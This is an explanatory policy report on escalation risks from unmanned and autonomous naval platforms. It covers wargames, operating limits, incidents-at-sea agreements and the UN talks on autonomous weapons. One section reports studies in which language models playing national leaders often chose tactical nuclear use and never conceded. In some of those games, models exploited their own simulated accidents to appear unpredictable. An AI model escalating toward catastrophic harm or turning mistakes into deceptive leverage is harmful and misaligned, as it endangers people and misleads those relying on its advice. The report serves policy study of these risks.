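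This account shows no clear step at which speed caused the escalation. Japan and the United States seem to have deliberately chosen to sink the submarine after concluding that China's behavior was unacceptable. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on moves by China's AI that the other side couldn't interpret, and on how easy it was to attack something with nobody aboard. The game therefore seems to be better evidence for the danger of misread actions than for a chain reaction between weapons.

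RAND found that players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, as the players for Japan and the United States did with their missile defenses. This is risky because the change makes the weapons more dangerous even if the signal fails. An opponent can't see how autonomous a system is set to be, so the signal works only if someone announces the change and the opponent believes the announcement.

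RAND called its report exploratory, and one game is limited evidence. Nobody played the same crisis without autonomous systems, so it is unclear whether the players would have escalated anyway.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test that CSIS ran in early 2023. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple had AI systems. Everything else was the same for both groups, including Purple's scripted moves, which became more aggressive each round.

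The difference had no observable effect on strategy. Both groups combined diplomatic, economic and military measures, and neither saw a significantly higher risk of nuclear escalation. Some players feared that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack. Others answered that software trained on many routine patrols and very few wars would probably predict another patrol. CSIS concluded that AI was as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

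The groups did diverge in the third round, after Purple had bombed bases and early-warning radars. Players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes, hoping to "escalate to de-escalate". Not knowing how an opponent uses AI may therefore be more dangerous than the AI itself, at least after fighting has begun.

CSIS pointed out that nobody had properly tested the idea of a "flash war", and its own games didn't either. The players only read about Purple's AI, no machine on either side made a move, and the opponent followed a script, so it couldn't react to anything. The games give a reason to doubt that experienced officials become reckless merely because a rival has AI, but they provide little evidence about what happens when two armed unmanned boats meet at night.

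### Language models in simulated crises

A separate argument began in 2026 over games in which language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. All three often used tactical nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The available moves included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them.

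Payne also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's move with a more aggressive one and telling only that model. Opponents couldn't distinguish these accidents from deliberate attacks, and some models tried to benefit from their own accidents by appearing unpredictable. A government whose boat fired by mistake would also struggle to convince its opponent that it was an accident, and might be tempted to exploit the mistake in the same way.

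Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would fight. They suspect that the models escalate because they were trained on books and articles on nuclear strategy, which cover threats and resolve much more than backing down.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, attribute the escalation to how the game was set up instead. In their version, models playing two nuclear-armed neighbors with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne had them choose from a menu, so they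 acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

Other experiments also suggest that the scenario and instructions have a large effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasized possible American coercion, and an emphasis on law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a prompt about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57%, and that making the models' answers less random cut it by up to 48%.

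Instructions don't explain everything, however. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models the same 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the leading role. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised that share for only three models. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

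These experiments are weak evidence about a weapon on a platform. A gun's software sorts radar tracks and camera images in seconds, without reading a briefing, playing a president or choosing between sanctions and a nuclear strike. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may shape the advice that reaches decision-makers, so the results would matter more if an officer asked one for options after a boat had fired, and that officer should at least ask more than once.

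### Letting the other side shoot first

Automation could also make a confrontation calmer. The captain of the Vincennes knew that the USS Stark had held its fire a year earlier and lost 37 sailors. A captain in that position can wait and perhaps lose the crew, or fire early and perhaps hit an airliner. The owner of an unmanned ship can let a suspicious aircraft come close, and even let it shoot first, because the worst likely outcome is the loss of a machine. If the aircraft does shoot, the owner no longer has to guess whether it was hostile.

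Automation can also give people more time. If software recognizes a missile in one second instead of four, the operator has three more seconds to think. Horowitz and colleagues think well-designed automation in nuclear forces could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

Automation can add to the pressure on operators. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence, with a siren and a flashing red screen. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even, but correctly reported a malfunction. Even a remote operator who is in no danger may panic if the equipment keeps signaling that an attack has begun.

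Letting unmanned boats absorb the first shot works best when there is only one shot. In a war, an opponent might start by attacking fifty unmanned boats at once to blind the fleet behind them, and a navy that waited to be sure could lose its warning of the main attack. In peacetime, an opponent might learn that the boats never shoot back and start sinking one every month. The owner could respond with escorts, sanctions or a strike of its own choosing, but it would have to tolerate losing more boats until it decided.

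The benefit also comes from holding fire, so it supports automated sensors and record-keeping more than automated guns. When the frigate Hessen fired at an MQ-9 over the Red Sea, the drone did not fire back, so the allies could investigate the incident without also having to deal with a damaged ship.

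## Agreements and operating limits that could reduce the risk

A navy can avoid many of these dangers by restricting how its own platforms operate, without waiting for a rival to agree. But every limit leaves the platforms somewhat less protected, and an opponent who discovers a limit can exploit it. An agreement that binds both sides would reduce that disadvantage, but governments wrote the existing agreements mainly for ships and aircraft with people aboard.

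### Limits a navy can adopt alone

The mildest limit is to make evasion the default. When a radar locks onto a drone, the drone leaves, so its operator doesn't have to guess what the radar's crew intend. The operator usually loses some surveillance time but no aircraft. Evasion works badly for slow craft. A Saildrone moves at a few knots and can't outrun a patrol boat, so telling it to evade means accepting its capture. An opponent can also clear an area easily by switching on a radar whenever a drone appears. The owner's best response is probably to send the drone back an hour later, because a radar that has to stay on all day reveals its position.

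A navy could also let its platforms destroy incoming weapons but never fire on whoever launched them. This helps when the attack is a mistake. If the MQ-9 that the German frigate Hessen fired on in 2024 had carried a suitable weapon, it could have shot at the two missiles without firing on the frigate. This rule also makes a chain of automatic shots less likely.

The drawback is that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a boat carries eight interceptors, uses one on each incoming drone and stops 80% of them. The chance that it stops eight in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and it would have no interceptor left for a ninth. An opponent with enough cheap drones can therefore sink the boat without risking any of its own people. It can also send sailors to tow the boat away, which gives the boat nothing to intercept.

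Limits on area, time and target type keep a weapon in the conditions for which its owner tested it, which should reduce false alarms. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that government experts at the UN had reached by December 2025, lists all three and adds a limit on the number of engagements, which limits the damage from a malfunction. If fifty boats may each fire once before a person has to re-arm them, a faulty update can cause at most fifty automatic shots. But a boat that has used its one shot can't stop a second attacker, so an opponent could send a decoy first. The opponent could also wait just outside the permitted area, or use trawlers if the software may fire only on naval craft.

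The choice of permitted targets depends on which harm a navy most wants to avoid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. This restriction makes weapons less likely to hit civilians but does much less to prevent escalation, since a foreign warship is about the worst target an unmanned boat could fire on in peacetime. A navy worried about starting a war would allow missiles as targets but not warships.

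Requiring a person's approval before firing on a crewed target guards against a machine causing the first deaths. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that this helps only if the person can see something the software hasn't already interpreted, such as a live camera picture rather than just a symbol marked "hostile". At close range the approval will sometimes come too late, and the navy will lose boats that an automatic gun might have saved. An opponent could slow the decision further by putting one sailor, or a convincing dummy, on a boat full of explosives.

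Disarming a platform when its control link fails keeps the decision to kill with a person, but it also lets an opponent disable the weapons by jamming the link and then capture the platform. A navy can reduce this risk by locking only the weapons that could hit people and leaving the interceptors on. It can also program the platform to wipe its memory and disable its gun if someone boards it. In a war, when an opponent will jam constantly, a government might reasonably lift the disarming rule before other limits.

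Records can help a platform's owner show that a correct shot was self-defense when it looks like an attack, though they don't prevent bad shots. The platform has to transmit its data during the patrol, because a record stored only on board could be lost if the platform sinks. To persuade people who suspect editing, the owner can also send a third party a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data, during the patrol. If a recording released later produces the same code, it hasn't been altered since the hash was sent. A matching code wouldn't show that the sensors were right. Releasing the recording also reveals how well the sensors work, so an opponent might stage an incident partly to find out.

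### The incidents agreements

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is the model for agreements between rivals. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow in May 1972, after years of close passes and collisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted signals when they maneuver near each other. Ships may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance.

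The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement sets no distances in meters. The two sides settled for general rules of conduct and left specific distances for later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on leaving them out. Twelve NATO members signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

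The agreement didn't end harassment. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke it six times in eight days in April 1980, while the USS Harlan County was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). But the Americans could name specific violations because both sides had accepted the same rules. The agreement also provides for regular meetings where naval officers can discuss such complaints in private.

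Its text fits unmanned platforms poorly. It defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, which excludes drones. It defines a warship in much the same words as the Law of the Sea Convention, so there is the same dispute over whether a crew ashore counts as the crew of an unmanned boat. The boat might still qualify as a naval auxiliary if it flies the required flag.

A second US-Soviet agreement, on dangerous military activities, is more useful here. It came into force on January 1, 1990, and defines "equipment" as any ship, aircraft or ground hardware of the armed forces, with no mention of a crew (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). The two sides agreed not to use lasers, or interfere with command networks, in ways that could damage the other side's equipment. Read literally, that covers jamming a drone's control link until the drone crashes. The agreement does not change the right of self-defense.

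Neither agreement covered the 2023 collision over the Black Sea. The MQ-9 wasn't an "aircraft" under the 1972 definition. It was "equipment" under the later agreement, but that agreement's short list of dangerous activities doesn't include dumping fuel on a drone or flying into its propeller. Russia still had to operate with due regard for the drone under general international law, but that duty is much vaguer.

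The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is newer and weaker. Twenty-one Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted it in Qingdao in April 2014. It is voluntary and not legally binding. It gives captains standard radio phrases and advises them not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radars at ships and aircraft they meet. It wouldn't apply to the coastal battery in Lin's question, which isn't a ship, but a destroyer that illuminated the drone with fire-control radar would be ignoring the code's advice. The code has no special provisions for unmanned craft, and whether an unmanned boat counts as a naval ship under it depends on the same dispute about crews.

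The United States and China added their own rules, also political commitments, for encounters at sea in November 2014 and in the air in September 2015. Under the air rules, military aircrew should keep a safe separation, identify themselves by radio and avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures. The rules don't appear to contain a procedure for intercepting an aircraft whose pilot is on the ground. A Chinese pilot could follow the intent of the rules by treating a drone like any other aircraft, but would have to guess which frequency its operator was monitoring.

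The American and Iranian navies are the two most in need of shared rules, since most of the recent American drone losses involved Iran. But Iran's navy has not adopted the Pacific code, and Iran doesn't appear to have an incidents agreement with the United States.

### An agreement for autonomous craft

In *AI and International Stability*, a January 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed filling this gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would adapt the 1972 model to craft that steer or fight without a person's direct control. Navies would agree on how such craft behave near each other and near crewed ships, so that a captain could predict what another country's machine would do next. The report also suggested marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

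Part of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement carries over easily to autonomous vessels, because software will keep a prescribed distance every time, even where a captain might be tempted to show off. But software won't learn from a near miss or apologize for it, as a captain can. It will repeat the maneuver until somebody changes the program. An autonomous version of the agreement would therefore need a quick way for one navy to tell another that its boats were behaving dangerously.

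The most valuable self-defense clause would probably let platforms fire automatically only at incoming weapons. Another could create a "hold fire" radio signal that both sides' software recognizes, since machines are likely to miss the informal signs that a captain wants to stop. An attacker could send the signal dishonestly to get closer, so a platform that receives it should keep its distance while holding fire.

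Neither navy could inspect the other's software, but an agreement could still rely on conduct that both sides can see. The 1972 agreement worked this way, although nobody could inspect a Soviet captain's intentions. Software is harder to judge by past conduct, because an update can change a whole fleet's behavior overnight and make years of good conduct a poor guide to the next patrol. Advance notice of major changes would help, if navies were willing to give it.

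No government is known to have put forward a treaty text based on the proposal. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 and was working on its autonomy policy when the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a broader statement of principles, in 2023. The declaration took up the idea of shared norms but contains no rules for encounters.

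More than 50 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by 2024. They promise legal reviews, testing, training, and oversight by senior officials of high-consequence systems. They also promise safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Such a safeguard would cover a gun that malfunctions, but not one that works as designed and sinks a patrol boat. The declaration isn't binding and has no provision on platform self-defense, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

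Support for statements of this kind has since weakened. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a text on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its successor, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

### The talks in Geneva

Binding rules on autonomous weapons would most likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed the subject since May 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that every other country supports. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule.

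The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems would have suited a cautious navy. It included limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements. States were also to make sure that they could switch a weapon off in time and that the weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission, and they would have to investigate incidents that might have broken the law of armed conflict. The draft had no provision on a platform defending itself.

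The experts adopted their final report in September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts, two of which matter for unmanned platforms. One removed the references to traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a weapon did what it did. The other narrowed the scope from international law in general to the law of armed conflict, which leaves out peacetime patrols, where the hard cases of platform defense arise. A treaty built on this text could do little to regulate a shot from an unmanned boat that starts a war, even if it regulated the boat's gun once the war was under way.

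Governments then disagreed about what to do with the report. At a preparatory meeting that month, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia restated its opposition to new restrictions. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everyone accepted. Britain also wanted to keep the work in the CCW and preserve consensus, without committing itself to a treaty.

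The review conference, which ended on November 21, 2026, agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, a Reuters report.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the mandate changed on the last night of the conference. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At around 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone. The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an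 instrument". Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over binding rules. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia, which operate many of the platforms in question, would probably stay out, at least at first. A ban can still influence countries that haven't joined it, but rules for encounters depend much more on reciprocity. If only one of two navies in a strait has promised to keep its guns pointed away, its captains still don't know what the other navy will do.

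Winning a vote is easier in the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority. Its disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3 in 2024 and by 156 to 5 in 2025. In 2026 the number in favor rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2025 text expressed concern about "miscalculations" and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Those phrases describe the danger of automatic return fire fairly well, but the resolution has no rule about it and isn't binding.

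American policy has moved away from even this kind of text. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States explained its opposition by saying the resolution could lead toward a global system of governance.

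### Announcing the rules

Although no treaty is likely soon, a government can make its platforms more predictable by saying in advance what they will do. The US Navy did something like this in May 2020, when it warned mariners in the Persian Gulf that it might regard armed vessels within 100 meters of an American naval vessel as a threat. It said its rules of engagement hadn't changed. Crews then knew what distance to keep, and by saying "might" the Navy remained free to hold its fire.

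A strong reason to publish the limit at which an operator may fire is that people who don't know it may cross it and be killed. Suppose an operator may fire on an armed vessel that ignores warnings and comes within 200 meters of an unmanned boat. If the navy keeps that distance secret, nervous crews will stay 500 meters away, but others will come in to 150 meters, and some of them may be killed even though they would have kept their distance had they known the limit. The argument for secrecy is that an opponent who knows the limit also knows how close it can safely get. A rival could keep its crews at 210 meters all week and obstruct the boat without any risk.

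Publishing restraint is harder to defend. A navy that announces that its boats always flee and never shoot at people has told every opponent that taking one is safe. Keeping quiet preserves some doubt, though perhaps not for long. Suppose an opponent starts out thinking it equally likely that the boats will shoot at boarders or won't, and that boats with permission to shoot would do so in half of all attempts. After five attempts without a shot, the opponent should put the chance that the boats have permission at

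0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The navy would have lost as many as five boats to protect a secret that was by then almost worthless. Secrecy lasts better for things that encounters don't reveal, such as what the sensors can detect, or which boats carry interceptors.

A government could publish the outline of its self-defense rules and keep the details secret. It might announce that its unmanned boats will destroy incoming weapons, that only a person can approve fire on a crewed vessel, and that it may respond to attacks later, at a time and place of its choosing. An opponent would then know what not to do without learning how to defeat the boats. The threat of a later response is the weakest part, since an opponent that has seized several boats without a response will stop believing it.

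The government could also tell a rival navy more than it tells the public. It could do this at regular meetings like those under the 1972 agreement, where officers can explain why a gun fired or what a boat does when its link fails, without ministers having to defend each answer publicly. The rival might use this information to plan the seizure of a boat, so a navy would want to share mainly the rules that protect sailors' lives.
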